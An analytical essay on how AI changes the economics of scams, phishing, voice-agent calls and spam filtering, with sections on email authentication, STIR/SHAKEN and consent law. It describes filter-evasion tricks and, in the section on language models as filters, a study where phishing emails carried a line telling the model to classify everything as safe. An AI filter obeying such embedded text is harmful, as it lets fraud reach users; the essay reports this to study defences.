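In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster befriends someone online, builds trust over weeks or months, and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment site. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations. Most were low-level scammers, and many of those were victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and chatted with them from scripts. The other 13% took over once a target was ready to invest, managed staff, laundered money or ran the technology.

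The workers ask early on about a target's job, family and investments, and drop people who seem unlikely to pay. They do this because gaining someone's trust takes so much labour, the problem Herley described. (A fake investment site, by contrast, costs a little over $200.) If a language model did the chatting, the operation would have less reason to drop anyone.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could do it by having 22 people exchange messages for a week with two partners. The participants believed both were human, but one was a language model. They trusted the model more and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human's. The test was very small, and it involved small favours rather than people's savings, but it suggests that scammers wouldn't have to accept worse conversations to get the lower cost. Insiders said that scam operations already use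 language models widely, including for translation.

Email fraudsters can make the same savings. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* reports that 18% of the malicious emails identified in 2025 were conversational attacks, which often ask the recipient to write back instead of sending a link. A person used to have to answer each reply.

### What a phone call costs

A voice agent is software that holds a phone conversation by combining a language model with speech recognition and a synthetic voice. Before voice agents, callers could play cheap recordings, but they had to pay people to answer questions.

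*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a voice agent called 240 people playing employees of a fictitious company. The agent got sensitive information from 52% of them, including 77% of those given no warning and 33% of those given the strongest warning. Each success cost $0.50 with no warning and $1.16 with the strongest, which implies about 38 cents per call in both cases. The participants had agreed to take part and had no secrets of their own at stake, so the success rates are weak evidence about real calls. Real callers also pay for many calls that end as soon as the person hears a stranger.

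*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) tested only whether an AI agent could carry out the rest of a scam, such as logging in to an account, once a gullible victim, played by a tester, gave it whatever it asked for. The agent succeeded 36% of the time, at an average cost of under $0.75 per success. Many of the failures came from mishearing a username or password. Excluding the bank transfer, which needed a lot of expensive web browsing, the paper's figures work out at 6 to 15 cents a minute.

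Voice agents now seem to be much cheaper than that, at least in China. Huxiu's *群众为啥不接陌生电话，三大运营商别装糊涂* (2026), a commentary on why people there no longer answer unknown numbers, puts the lowest price of an AI sales call at a little over 0.1 yuan (under two US cents) a minute. It says one agent can make more than a thousand calls a day. Most of these calls must be very short, unless an agent can hold several conversations at once. A thousand calls in ten hours leaves 36 seconds for each, which would cost about a cent.

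The next table compares break-even conversion rates. I assume a two-minute conversation, $50 profit on a sale and $5,000 from a successful fraud. The wages are also my assumptions. The human and 2024 rows include 1.5 cents a minute for the phone line.

| Caller | Cost per call | Sales needed | Frauds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person paid $20 an hour | 70 cents | 1 in 70 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Person paid $4 an hour | 16 cents | 1 in 300 | 1 in 30,000 |
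| Voice agent, US prices in 2024 | 15 to 33 cents | 1 in 330 to 1 in 150 | 1 in 33,000 to 1 in 15,000 |
| Voice agent, Chinese price in 2026 | about 4 cents | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 125,000 |
| Recorded pitch | 0.25 cents | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2 million |

In 2024, a voice agent cost about as much as a worker on a very low wage. At the Chinese price, it costs about a quarter as much as that worker and a seventeenth as much as one paid $20 an hour. A recording is still far cheaper, so a voice agent is the better choice only if it makes at least 16 times as many sales per call. It may well do so for anything that people want to ask questions about. A caller could also play a recording first and bring in the agent only for people who respond, using the recording as a filter like Herley's absurd letter.

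Cheap calls also give sellers less reason to choose whom to call. If a call costs 70 cents, it makes sense to spend three cents on AI research to find out whether the person is a likely buyer. If the call costs four cents, the research saves very little, and the seller might as well call everyone. The same is true of email, where researching a person costs almost 400 times as much as sending them a message. Senders will therefore use AI research mainly to make messages more persuasive, rather than to send fewer irrelevant ones.

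Herley suggested wasting scammers' time as a defence, because every fake prospect makes real victims harder to find. Some people in China try this on AI sales agents, for instance by getting them to recite a classical Chinese text. But ten minutes of recitation costs the caller about 20 cents and takes up about $4 of the other person's time, at $25 an hour. The defence works better if software also answers the call. Huxiu mentions Apate, an Australian system that keeps scammers busy with AI conversations.

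Voice cloning, software that imitates a particular person's voice, has also become cheap. Asaf Cidon, a Columbia professor who worked on the spam study, says in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that voice cloning will probably make impersonation much more effective once attackers adopt it widely.

### Getting the message in and the money out

One objection is that the work of writing messages never held spam back. Senders still have to get past filters, and fraudsters still have to turn a stolen password into cash. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues themselves conclude that cheap AI writing moves the main difficulty back to delivery.

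For bulk email the objection is correct. Three quarters of the Storm emails failed to get past the first blocks, and better writing would not have helped the many that were refused because of where they came from. The objection is weaker for small numbers of personal emails. When Czybik and colleagues tested their emails against the university's commercial filter, it flagged only one of 3,949.

Cashing out is a harder problem. Herley points out that thieves can steal passwords by the million, but emptying the accounts means recruiting and managing "mules", people who pass the stolen money along. The agent that Fang and colleagues built transferred money out of a real bank account in one attempt out of five, so AI can do part of the work. But someone still has to own the account that receives the money, and the bank may reverse the transfer.

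As a rough estimate, if AI replaced only the staff in the Myanmar division who find and chat with targets, the division would need 13% of its current workforce. Its labour costs would fall by a factor of eight at most, and probably by less, because the remaining staff are senior and many of those replaced are coerced into working for little or nothing. If the division then found more victims, it would need more people to take their money. Cash-out therefore limits the savings, though they could still be fairly large.

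Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. They also cite an older simulation in which phishing was generally so unprofitable that only people with a strong taste for risk would try it. Multiplying a very small profit by 50 may still leave a small profit, but a much smaller change can make a fraud that used to lose money worth attempting.

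So far, reported losses are low. Chen and colleagues cite $10.3 million for phishing that involved language models in 2025, less than a thousandth of the $12.5 billion that Americans reported losing to all scams in 2024. The true figure must be higher, since victims usually can't tell whether AI wrote the email that fooled them, but nobody knows by how much.

### Lawful senders

A dentist or gym has no trouble collecting its customers' money, so the limit on cash-out doesn't apply. If AI makes its sales calls cheaper, it can simply make more of them. The author of the Huxiu article describes getting a tooth filled and then hearing from sellers of cleanings and implants for years. (These businesses are legal, but their calls may not be. A 2020 government notice tells Chinese phone companies to restrict call centres that ring people without their consent.)

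For these callers, the phone number can cost more than the call. A former insurance seller, a friend of the author, said the best lists cost about two yuan per number, which would pay for more than ten minutes of AI calling. Once a seller has bought a number, calling it again costs very little, which may be part of why the calls go on for years.

Submitting a job application online was already free before AI, and most of the work was reading about the employer and writing a suitable letter. If an applicant values an hour at $25 and an interview at $500, an application that takes an hour is worthwhile only if the chance of an interview is at least one in 20. If AI cuts the work to a minute, a chance of one in 1,200 is enough. These numbers are illustrative, but any large fall in the time per application will lead people to apply for jobs they have little chance of getting.

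Applications for an advertised job aren't spam, however many arrive, because the employer asked for them. They still compete for the employer's attention, as Anderson and de Palma describe, and the employer becomes less likely to read a good applicant's letter properly. The employer also learns less from the letter than before. An applicant who had clearly spent an evening reading about the company probably wanted the job, but software can now do that reading for three cents.

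## Filters, and how senders adapt to them

A spam filter can judge a message by its content or by its sender's reputation. The content is the text, links and attachments. Reputation is the record of the server, domain or address that sent the message, such as how much mail it has sent and how many recipients complained. Spammers can disguise the content, and they can escape a bad reputation by switching to a new server, domain or address. Honest strangers can have trouble too, because a newly set up domain has no record.

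### From the server to the junk folder

Before accepting an email, the receiving server looks up the sending server's numerical address on a blocklist, such as the one Spamhaus keeps. If the address is listed, the receiving server can refuse the message without scanning its contents. This check takes little computing power and stops most spam. By its own figures, Yahoo refused 80% of incoming email in 2011 because of the sending server's address alone. Receiving servers refused about the same share of the Storm botnet's pharmacy emails at this stage.

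Emails that pass this check go to a classifier, a program that has learned from past emails what spam looks like. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, trained several classifiers on 24,000 phishing emails and 96,000 legitimate ones. One common method, which they used, gives each word in an email a score:

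score = log(1 + *c*) × log(*N* / *n*)

Here *c* is the number of times the word appears in the email, *N* is the number of emails in the collection, and *n* is the number of those that contain the word. A word in every email scores zero, while a word that appears twice in this email but in only one email in a thousand overall scores about 7.6 (using natural logarithms). The classifier learns from the labelled examples how strongly each word points towards or away from phishing, and combines these signals to classify the email. A large provider's filter also checks the links, the sender's reputation, and whether the message comes from the domain it names.

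If the filter classifies an email as spam, it sends the email to the junk folder. Recipients can correct the filter by marking a message as "spam" or "not spam", and the provider uses these reports to retrain the classifier and update the sender's reputation.

When a stranger's email goes to the junk folder, the sender hears nothing and may assume that the recipient isn't interested, even if the recipient would have wanted the email. This can be worse for the sender than having the email refused by the server, because a refusal normally produces a failure notice and the sender can then try another way of getting in touch.

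### Moves and countermoves

Early content filters looked for words like "Viagra", so spammers wrote "V1agra", which people can read but a word list misses. Kulal and colleagues tested this trick using software that misspells words in a phishing email until a classifier no longer recognises it. This worked on 431 of the 443 emails that one classifier had originally caught. They then ran the altered emails through a spelling corrector and a program that separates words that have been run together, and the same classifier caught 406 of the 431. Against a different attack program, this defence worked on only 232 of 415 emails.

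Spammers also put their text in pictures to evade filters that read only text, and providers responded with software that reads pictures. When blocklists cut off spammers' own servers, they moved to botnets, networks of thousands of infected home computers whose addresses had no bad record. Blocklist operators then began to list whole ranges of home connections, because there is rarely a good reason to deliver mail directly from one. Rao and Reiley describe how spammers exploited user reports by opening accounts with a mail provider, sending their own spam to those accounts, and voting that it was "not spam".

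Senders still hide text. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.9 million phishing emails reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry group, between June 2025 and June 2026. In one of them, a button read "Download SSA Document", but the underlying code had invisible digits between the letters, so a search of the code for that phrase would fail. About 139,000 of the emails had a PDF attached, and in 79% of these the PDF contained a request that was missing from the message. Some of the messages consisted of little more than the recipient's name.

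The latest way to disguise spam is to write it with AI. Clumsy English used to help both filters and people recognize spam, but AI now writes about half of the spam that Barracuda catches. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that the wording of AI-written phishing emails was closer to that of legitimate emails than the wording of older phishing was. Kulal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a spam filter's accuracy fell from 96% to 78% when ChatGPT wrote the spam, which means it made more than five times as many mistakes. Toth and colleagues cite another in which classifiers trained on old emails lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on AI-written ones.

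Some of this loss comes from out-of-date training, so retraining on AI-written emails should recover part of it. These experiments also tested only the content check, whereas a real filter would still block a well-written email from a blocklisted server. But Toth and colleagues also cite a test of filters in everyday use, including Gmail's, which caught substantially less phishing once AI had reworded it.

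### How many blocked messages were wanted

Two numbers describe how well a filter works. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of spam that it blocks, and the false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of wanted messages that it blocks by mistake. If spam makes up a share *s* of all mail, the share of blocked messages that were wanted is

(1 − *s*)*f* / (*sd* + (1 − *s*)*f*)

So the same filter can be right about nearly everything it blocks in one mailbox and wrong about much of it in another.

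*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on 179 English emails. The models caught 89% to 100% of the phishing and wrongly flagged 2.4% to 24.1% of the legitimate mail. The table applies the models' rates to 1,000 emails, and does the same for an invented filter that catches 95% of spam and wrongly blocks 1% of wanted mail. Each of the last three columns shows how many of the blocked emails were wanted.

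| Filter | Detection rate | False-positive rate | 20% spam | 50% spam | 90% spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented filter | 95% | 1% | 8 of 198 (4%) | 5 of 480 (1%) | 1 of 856 (0.1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.9% | 2.4% | 19 of 197 (10%) | 12 of 457 (3%) | 2 of 803 (0.3%) |
| GPT-4o | 88.9% | 10% | 80 of 258 (31%) | 50 of 495 (10%) | 10 of 810 (1%) |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 24.1% | 193 of 393 (49%) | 121 of 621 (19%) | 24 of 924 (3%) |

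When 90% of mail is spam, even Grok-3 is correct on 97% of the emails it blocks, because there are fewer wanted emails to block by mistake. But it still blocks 24% of wanted mail regardless of how much of the total is spam, and that is the rate that matters to a wanted sender.

The three columns could also describe one mailbox at different stages of filtering. Suppose 900 of 1,000 emails are spam, and a blocklist refuses 800 of them without blocking any wanted mail. The classifier then gets 100 spam emails and 100 wanted ones, so 50% of its mail is spam. If it catches 75 of those spam emails and makes no mistakes, 25 of the remaining 125 emails are spam, or 20%. Each further check works on cleaner mail, so a larger share of what it blocks will be wanted. This may partly explain why just over half the messages in the spam folder that Motherboard examined weren't spam.

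The detection rates in the table are for phishing. They would probably be much lower for ordinary spam, since even Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised less than 29% of it in the test by Toth and colleagues. The sample had only nine phishing emails, so the difference between 89% and 100% is a single email. The false-positive rates are a little more reliable because they come from 170 legitimate emails, though Claude Sonnet 4's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%.

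All three models made more mistakes when Hasan and colleagues had the emails translated into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4's average false-positive rate rose from 2.4% to 24.1%, and reached 30.6% in Bangla. People who use those languages would lose far more wanted mail to the same filter.

### Language models as filters

Newer models still face a trade-off between catching phishing and blocking legitimate mail. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 machine-written emails, half of them phishing, under ten sets of instructions. On average across six general instructions, GPT-5.2 caught 94.7% of the phishing but blocked 51.7% of the legitimate mail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 96.9% and blocked 70.2% of the legitimate mail, while Gemini 3 Flash caught only 61.5% and blocked 11.1%.

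The instructions often mattered more than the model. GPT-4o mini missed under 1% of phishing emails when told to put security first, and 97% when told to put efficiency first. More specific instructions worked much better, mostly because they told the models to check whether links led to the sender's own domain. With the best of these instructions, GPT-5.2 caught 93.4% of phishing emails and blocked only 2% of legitimate ones.

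That 2% is too low for real mail. In the test, 98.4% of the legitimate emails linked to the sender's own domain, but colleagues routinely send each other links to Google Docs or Zoom. Litvak wrote 100 legitimate emails with such links, and under the domain-matching instruction GPT-4o mini blocked 72 of them and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89. A fraudster can also easily satisfy the rule by registering a domain and using it for both the sender's address and the link. Under this rule, GPT-4o mini caught 93.7% of the phishing overall, but only 30.1% of the emails that used this trick.

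Malik, Ahmad and Khalid (2026), in *JEV vs. LLMs*, compared four systems, including Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, on 1,500 emails. The best was Jev 1.13, a model built to return decisions instead of text. It caught 98% of the phishing, but its results imply that it also flagged about 38% of the legitimate mail. This is weak evidence of what such systems can do, because they received only the sender, the subject and a few summary facts such as the email's length. Jev checked a thousand emails for 1.5 cents, less than a fifth of what it cost to send a thousand through a rented botnet. Reading whole emails would cost more, but filters can use AI cheaply too.

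A language model can also take the recipient into account. Al Barwani, Amara Korba and Anwar (2026), in *User-Centric Phishing Detection*, built a system that searches the user's past legitimate mail for the five emails most similar to the new one. It gives these to the model, along with reputation reports on the sender's domain and the links. On a collection of 500 emails, this cut one model's false-positive rate from 12% to 4%. The system would probably help least with a stranger's first email about a new subject, since nothing in the user's old mail would resemble it.

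Sender details also helped in the test by Toth and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly labelled 398 valid emails as phishing when it received only the subject and body, and 215 when it also received the sender, links and attachment names. Qwen 2.5 mislabelled only 29 valid emails but missed 1,190 phishing emails, compared with Gemini's 33.

When a language model filters email, senders have a new way to try to evade it: writing instructions to the model in the message. Hasan and colleagues added a line to 1,000 phishing emails telling the model that its new task was to classify everything as safe. Claude Sonnet 4 then let through 1.3% of them, GPT-4o 4.2% and Grok-3 12.3%, though the models might have missed some of these without the added line. All three still caught most of the emails.

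### Invoices that ask for a phone call

Of the phishing emails that Park and colleagues collected, 73% asked the recipient to follow a link, and 13.6% asked for offline contact, which means a phone call or a message on a service such as WhatsApp. But 59% of the fake invoices asked for offline contact. These emails typically claim that PayPal or another company has charged the recipient, and give a number to call to cancel the charge.

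To find out whether this was new, Park and colleagues used the same language model, GPT-5.1, to sort the Nazario corpus, an older public collection of phishing. The share of its fake invoices that asked for offline contact rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. Most of the change came in the final year, when the share asking for a click on a link fell from 54.1% to 33.6%. The two collections looked similar for 2025, so the older one is probably a reasonable guide to earlier years.

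Senders may be using phone numbers to get around filters that only check links. A blocklist of numbers wouldn't help much either, because the PDFs contained 44,344 different numbers, and the ten most common appeared in only 10.7% of the PDFs that had one. Fake invoices had also moved away from links before. Between 2017 and 2018, the share that asked people to open an attachment rose from 5.4% to 26.2%, while the share with links fell from 86.5% to 57.1%.

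But filters also check the links in fake account warnings, and at least 90% of those emails still asked for a click in every year from 2015 to 2025. This is probably because scammers send them to get passwords, which a fake login page can collect without any further work. When someone calls about an invoice, a fraudster can talk them into much more, such as transferring money or installing software. Phone calls might therefore have become more common even without link filters, because they earn more. Voice agents could have contributed by making the calls cheaper to answer, but Park and colleagues did not investigate who was answering.

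A few large campaigns could also account for much of the jump, since the study removed exact copies but counted reworded versions separately. Link filtering is probably one cause of the change, but it can't be the only one. Checking links can't stop the 18.2% of all phishing emails that asked only for something that didn't involve a link. Silencing unknown callers doesn't help against these emails either, because the victim makes the call.

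### Recognising a synthetic voice

The person who answers a phone call usually has to do the filtering, unless software questions the caller first. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can hear that a scam caller's voice is synthetic. They wrote openings for four scam calls, about bank fraud, tax, a lottery and a prize. A synthetic voice and a human voice each read every opening twice, once calmly and once urgently, which made 16 recordings of 10 to 15 seconds each. Twenty-two Americans heard all the recordings and labelled each one "AI", "human" or "unsure".

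On average, people got 6 of the 16 right, or 37.5%, slightly more than the third they would get by choosing at random among "human", "AI" and "unsure". Bhatti and colleagues call this worse than chance because they compare it with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, and they count every "unsure" as wrong. A more informative result is that people hardly said "AI" more often for synthetic voices than for human ones. "Human" was the most common answer for six of the eight synthetic recordings, and people mistook most of the eight human recordings for AI.

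Participants took pauses and "um" as signs of a real person, but the scripts had the same hesitations in both versions. Many were confident in their wrong answers. Those with security training did about as badly as everyone else.

The study was small and used only two synthetic voices and two human speakers. People might do better on a real call than they did with short recordings, because they could ask questions and notice strange replies or delays. Recognising a synthetic voice would still be of limited use, because many scammers are human and some AI callers may be legitimate, such as a friend's assistant calling about dinner.

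### Do filters have to lose?

Spammers have been finding ways around filters for decades, and email still works. Rao and Reiley estimated that filters kept all but 2% or 3% of spam out of people's inboxes. AI lets spammers reword a message as often as they like for almost nothing, but the history so far suggests that filters won't necessarily fail.

An imperfect filter is still useful because each email it stops raises the spammer's cost per delivered email. Suppose a blocklist refuses 750 of a spammer's 1,000 emails, and a classifier misses 4% of the rest. Ten emails arrive. If AI writing raises the miss rate to 22%, as in the experiment that Kulal and colleagues cite, 55 arrive. For the spammer, this is equivalent to a price cut of more than 80% on each delivered email, and recipients would notice the increase. But the blocklist still stops 750 emails however well AI writes them, and the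 provider can retrain the classifier or replace it with a language model.

Many of the tricks also have drawbacks for the sender. Misspelled words make a shop look less trustworthy, and a phone number is useful only if someone answers it. A filter that forces spammers to use such tricks reduces their profits even if some messages get through.

Filters do much worse against small numbers of careful emails. In the test by Czybik and colleagues, nearly all the personalised phishing emails got past the university's filter. Such emails are too few to give their sender a bad reputation, and their text may contain nothing suspicious.

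Even experts often can't tell from the text alone whether a message is a scam. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) collected 2,742 messages and had people label them as scams, clean or uncertain. "Uncertain" meant that an expert couldn't decide without further information, such as the sender's address, and 802 messages, or 29%, got this label. The share would be lower in an ordinary inbox, because many of the messages came from people who had asked on Reddit whether something was a scam. The best language models, all from 2024, gave the right label about 65% of the time. They did better than a smaller classifier trained for the task, especially on scams unlike those in its training data, so language models should at least make filters less dependent on past examples of a trick.

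Better models will surely improve on these figures, but they can learn only so much from a message. If a stranger writes a clear and truthful email offering a real service, a filter has no lie to detect. Whether the email is wanted depends on the recipient, whose needs can change from one week to the next. Someone who has deleted forty emails from recruiters may welcome the forty-first after losing a job, but a filter that has learned from those deletions will probably put it in the junk folder.

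### Why filtering favours large providers

Much of the cost of a filter is fixed. A provider has to pay engineers to track spammers' new tricks and retrain classifiers whether it has ten thousand users or a hundred million. If this costs $5 million a year, it comes to $500 per user for the small provider and five cents for the large one.

Large providers also have better evidence. A spam campaign that emails one in every ten thousand people reaches about ten thousand users of the large provider, which can use the first few reports to protect the rest. The small provider's users get one copy between them, and it looks like any other email from a stranger.

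Small providers can make up some of the difference by using a shared blocklist such as Spamhaus's or by paying a security company to filter their mail. Cheap language models may also help, since they can recognise many scams without the provider having to train a model. But they can't replace records of who has been sending what to whom, and large providers have far more of these records.

The same advantage affects senders. A small business that runs its own mail server may send too few emails to build a good reputation, so a strict filter has little evidence that its mail is legitimate. The simplest solution is to send through a large provider whose servers already have a good reputation. Anyone can still email anyone, but in practice a few companies decide how much of that mail arrives, and a stranger whose email they wrongly put in the junk folder has no easy way of finding out.

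## Sender authentication and the law on spam

A sender's reputation is useful to a filter only if nobody else can send under the same name. Sender authentication is a technical check that a message or call comes from the domain or number it names. Recipients also care whether the sender is allowed to contact them and whether they want to hear from the sender, but they can't learn either from a "verified" label next to a phone number.

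Suppose a roofer calls every house on a street from the firm's genuine number. Whether the calls are legal depends on the country, on which homeowners have joined a do-not-call list, and on whether a person or a machine is speaking. Only the homeowner with a leak wants the call. By contrast, when a hospital withholds its number, the call is legal and the patient wants it, but the patient can't tell who is calling.

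### How a server checks an email's domain

Mail providers rely on three checks, which all use the internet's directory of domain names. Only a domain's owner can publish entries for it, so other servers can trust those entries.

Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. When a server connects, the receiving server takes the domain from the return address and checks whether the connecting server is on that domain's list. But recipients rarely see the return address. A fraudster can put their own domain there, pass SPF, and still type a bank's address in the "From" line.

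With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server computes a short fingerprint of the text and of details such as the subject and "From" line, then signs it with a secret key. The receiving server fetches the public key of the domain named in the signature and uses it to check the signature. A valid signature means that someone with the domain's secret key signed the message and nobody has changed the signed parts since. But the fraudster can still sign with their own domain and name the bank in the "From" line.

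Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) closes this gap by requiring an email to pass SPF or DKIM for the domain in its "From" line. The domain's owner also publishes a policy for emails that fail, in which the owner can ask other servers to do nothing special, treat the emails as suspicious or refuse them.

| Email | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster names a bank in the "From" line but uses their own domain for the rest | Passes | Passes | Fails |
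| A fraudster registers a domain that looks like the bank's | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A spammer opens a free mail account | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A fraudster takes over a real supplier's account | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A mailing list adds a footer to a member's genuine email | Passes | Fails | Fails |

DMARC can stop a fraudster from using a bank's exact domain if the bank has asked other servers to refuse such emails. It does not stop the next three cases, because those senders control the domain or account they are using. Wanted mail can also fail, as in the mailing list case, which is one reason many domain owners hesitate to ask for refusal.

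Authentication still makes spam more expensive, because a spammer who can't forge a reputable domain has to keep buying new domains. If a domain costs $10 and filters take 100,000 emails to recognise it as a spammer's, it adds 0.01 cents to the cost of each email, a little more than a botnet charged for delivery. If filters need only 1,000 emails, it adds 1 cent. How much authentication helps therefore depends on how fast filters recognise spammers' new domains, and on how harshly they treat honest senders whose domains are also new.

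### What the large mail providers require

Since February 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends about 5,000 or more emails a day to its users to set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Marketing emails must also have a one-click way to unsubscribe. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, and Microsoft began requiring the three checks from high-volume senders to its Outlook.com and Hotmail users in May 2025. A sender can meet the DMARC requirement with the weakest policy, without asking email providers to reject forged messages.

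Gmail and Yahoo also tell bulk senders to keep spam reports below 0.3% of their mail. It is the only one of these requirements that depends on whether people want the emails, and it is quite lenient. A recruiter who emails 5,000 engineers can annoy nearly all of them and stay within the limit if fewer than 15 report it.

Personalised phishing, which AI has made cheaper, can also stay below the volume threshold. Czybik and colleagues' software wrote 4,010 personalised phishing emails in about 50 hours, so one domain could have sent them all without becoming a bulk sender under Gmail's rule. Smaller senders also face some requirements, but a fraudster who owns a domain can easily set up SPF and DKIM for it.

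### How phone companies sign a call

The American system for authenticating calls is called STIR/SHAKEN, after the two sets of standards behind it. It addresses the problem that Peterson and colleagues described in 2014, that phones display whatever calling number arrives. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, made the largest ones adopt it by the end of June 2021. It works as follows:

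1. The caller's phone company decides how much it knows about the caller and the number, and gives the call a grade.
2. It writes a short record containing the calling number, the number called, the time and the grade. It signs the record with a secret key and attaches it to the request that sets up the call.
3. The recipient's phone company fetches the signer's certificate and checks the signature. It also compares the record with the call, so that nobody can copy a signature from one call to another.
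4. The recipient's phone may then show a tick or the word "verified". The phone company can also use the result when it decides whether to block the call or label it as likely spam.

The grades describe what the signing company knows:

| Grade | The company knows who its customer is | The company knows the customer may use this number |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No, only where the call entered its network | No |

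STIR/SHAKEN grades don't depend on why the customer is calling, so a spammer who rents a number in the ordinary way can get an A. Josh Bercu, who runs the phone industry's group for tracing illegal calls, said of such callers, "They have the right to use the number. They're still making bad calls." He was speaking on a panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *How to Fight Back Against Fraudulent Robocalls* (2026), where he and Joel Bernstein of the numbering company Somos both treated STIR/SHAKEN as only part of a solution. Bernstein would rather give vetted callers their own credentials.

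Renting phone numbers adds little to the cost of a robocall if each number can be used for thousands of calls. In July 2026, a single robocall campaign offering "pre-approved" loans made more than 40 million calls from thousands of numbers, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). If it used 5,000 numbers, it made about 8,000 calls from each. At an assumed $1 per number, renting them would add about a hundredth of a cent to each recorded call, which otherwise costs a quarter of a cent. If phone companies labelled each number as spam after 100 calls and the campaign then replaced it, renting numbers would add a full cent per call, making each call about five times as expensive.

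A related idea, call branding, puts the caller's name on the screen, sometimes with a logo and the reason for the call. In October 2025, the FCC proposed that phone companies that mark a call as verified should also show the caller's verified name. This would help a patient whose hospital is calling, but it would do less for someone who gets a call from an unfamiliar lender, since a fraudulent company can have a genuine name.

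### Old equipment and foreign calls

A signature travels as data in an internet call's set-up request, and older telephone equipment can't carry it. If a call passes through even one old exchange, the signature is lost, even when the phone companies at both ends use internet calling. The recipient's phone company then can't distinguish a legitimate call that lost its signature from a call that was never signed. If it blocked every unsigned call, it would block many that people want.

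Calls from abroad have a similar problem. Most foreign phone companies don't take part in the American system, so the US company that brings a call into the country often has to sign it. That company usually knows only which foreign company handed over the call, so it gives the call a C. An American tourist phoning home can get the same grade as a foreign fraudster displaying a false American number.

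Foreign callers can avoid a C attestation by getting American numbers and sending their calls through a US provider. On 19 November 2026, the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US numbers, as Mack (2026) reports in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*. The vote also restricts providers that use equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, according to KFBK News Radio's *FCC Blocks Chinese Firms From U.S. Phone Number Access* (2026). The FCC's aims included preventing both espionage and robocalls. The vote may have little effect on robocalls, because a caller who can't get numbers directly from one company may still be able to rent them from another.

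### Who needs permission to call or write

US law treats live calls, automated calls and email differently. The table compares its main rules with those of Germany, which is stricter.

| Law | What it covers | Does the sender need permission first? |
|---|---|---|
| Do Not Call rules (US) | Sales calls by a person | Only if the number is on the registry |
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act (US) | Calls to cellphones in a recorded or artificial voice | Yes, with a few exceptions |
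| CAN-SPAM Act (US) | Commercial email | No, but the sender must stop when asked |
| Unfair competition law (Germany) | Sales calls and marketing email to consumers | Yes, except for some email to existing customers |

Americans had put about 258.5 million numbers on the Do Not Call Registry by September 2025, according to the FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025). Sellers must check the registry at least every 31 days and remove newly added numbers from their call lists. But only about 9,400 to 12,100 organisations a year consulted it between 2021 and 2025. Scammers who already break the law may ignore the registry, as Gephardt (2026) notes in *Utah spam call complaints surge after years of declines*.

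CAN-SPAM lets any business email any stranger until the stranger objects. The email must name its sender truthfully, include a postal address and offer a way to opt out. A recruiter who writes to five thousand engineers can easily meet these requirements, so the law allows much of what counts as spam under the two-condition definition.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act, or TCPA, is the most important of these laws for AI calls. It dates from 1991 and restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial, even if they can hold a conversation. A business therefore needs consent before a voice agent calls someone's cellphone, and a sales call requires written consent. (The Supreme Court decided in 2025 that trial judges don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the TCPA, so a court could still disagree.)

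This takes away much of what a law-abiding US business could save by using AI for cold calls. Recipients can sue for $500 per illegal call, and up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. Suppose a dental chain has a voice agent make 10,000 calls without consent, at four cents each. The calls cost $400, but the recipients could claim $5 million. The chain would be much safer paying a person 70 cents a call to make first contact and skipping numbers on the Do Not Call Registry.

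The same threat does little to deter fraudsters whom nobody can find or who keep no money in the country, so the law mainly restrains identifiable businesses with assets there.

German law goes further by requiring a consumer's express consent before any sales call, even one from a human. Sellers must keep a record of that consent, and the regulator can fine them up to €300,000. Few people agree in advance to calls from a company they have never heard of, so the rule nearly bans companies from first contacting consumers with a sales call. A roofer, for example, would have to leave a leaflet instead. Calls to businesses need only presumed consent, so an oven seller has more freedom to ring bakeries. Even so, the German regulator still gets tens of thousands of complaints a year about illegal sales calls.

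In Anderson and de Palma's model, letting people opt out of calls is better than banning them, because some people would have welcomed the calls. This favours the American approach, but only for honest sellers who respect the opt-out list. One advantage of the German rule is that consumers can tell at once that a sales call is illegal if they never agreed to it.

### Changes to the consent rules

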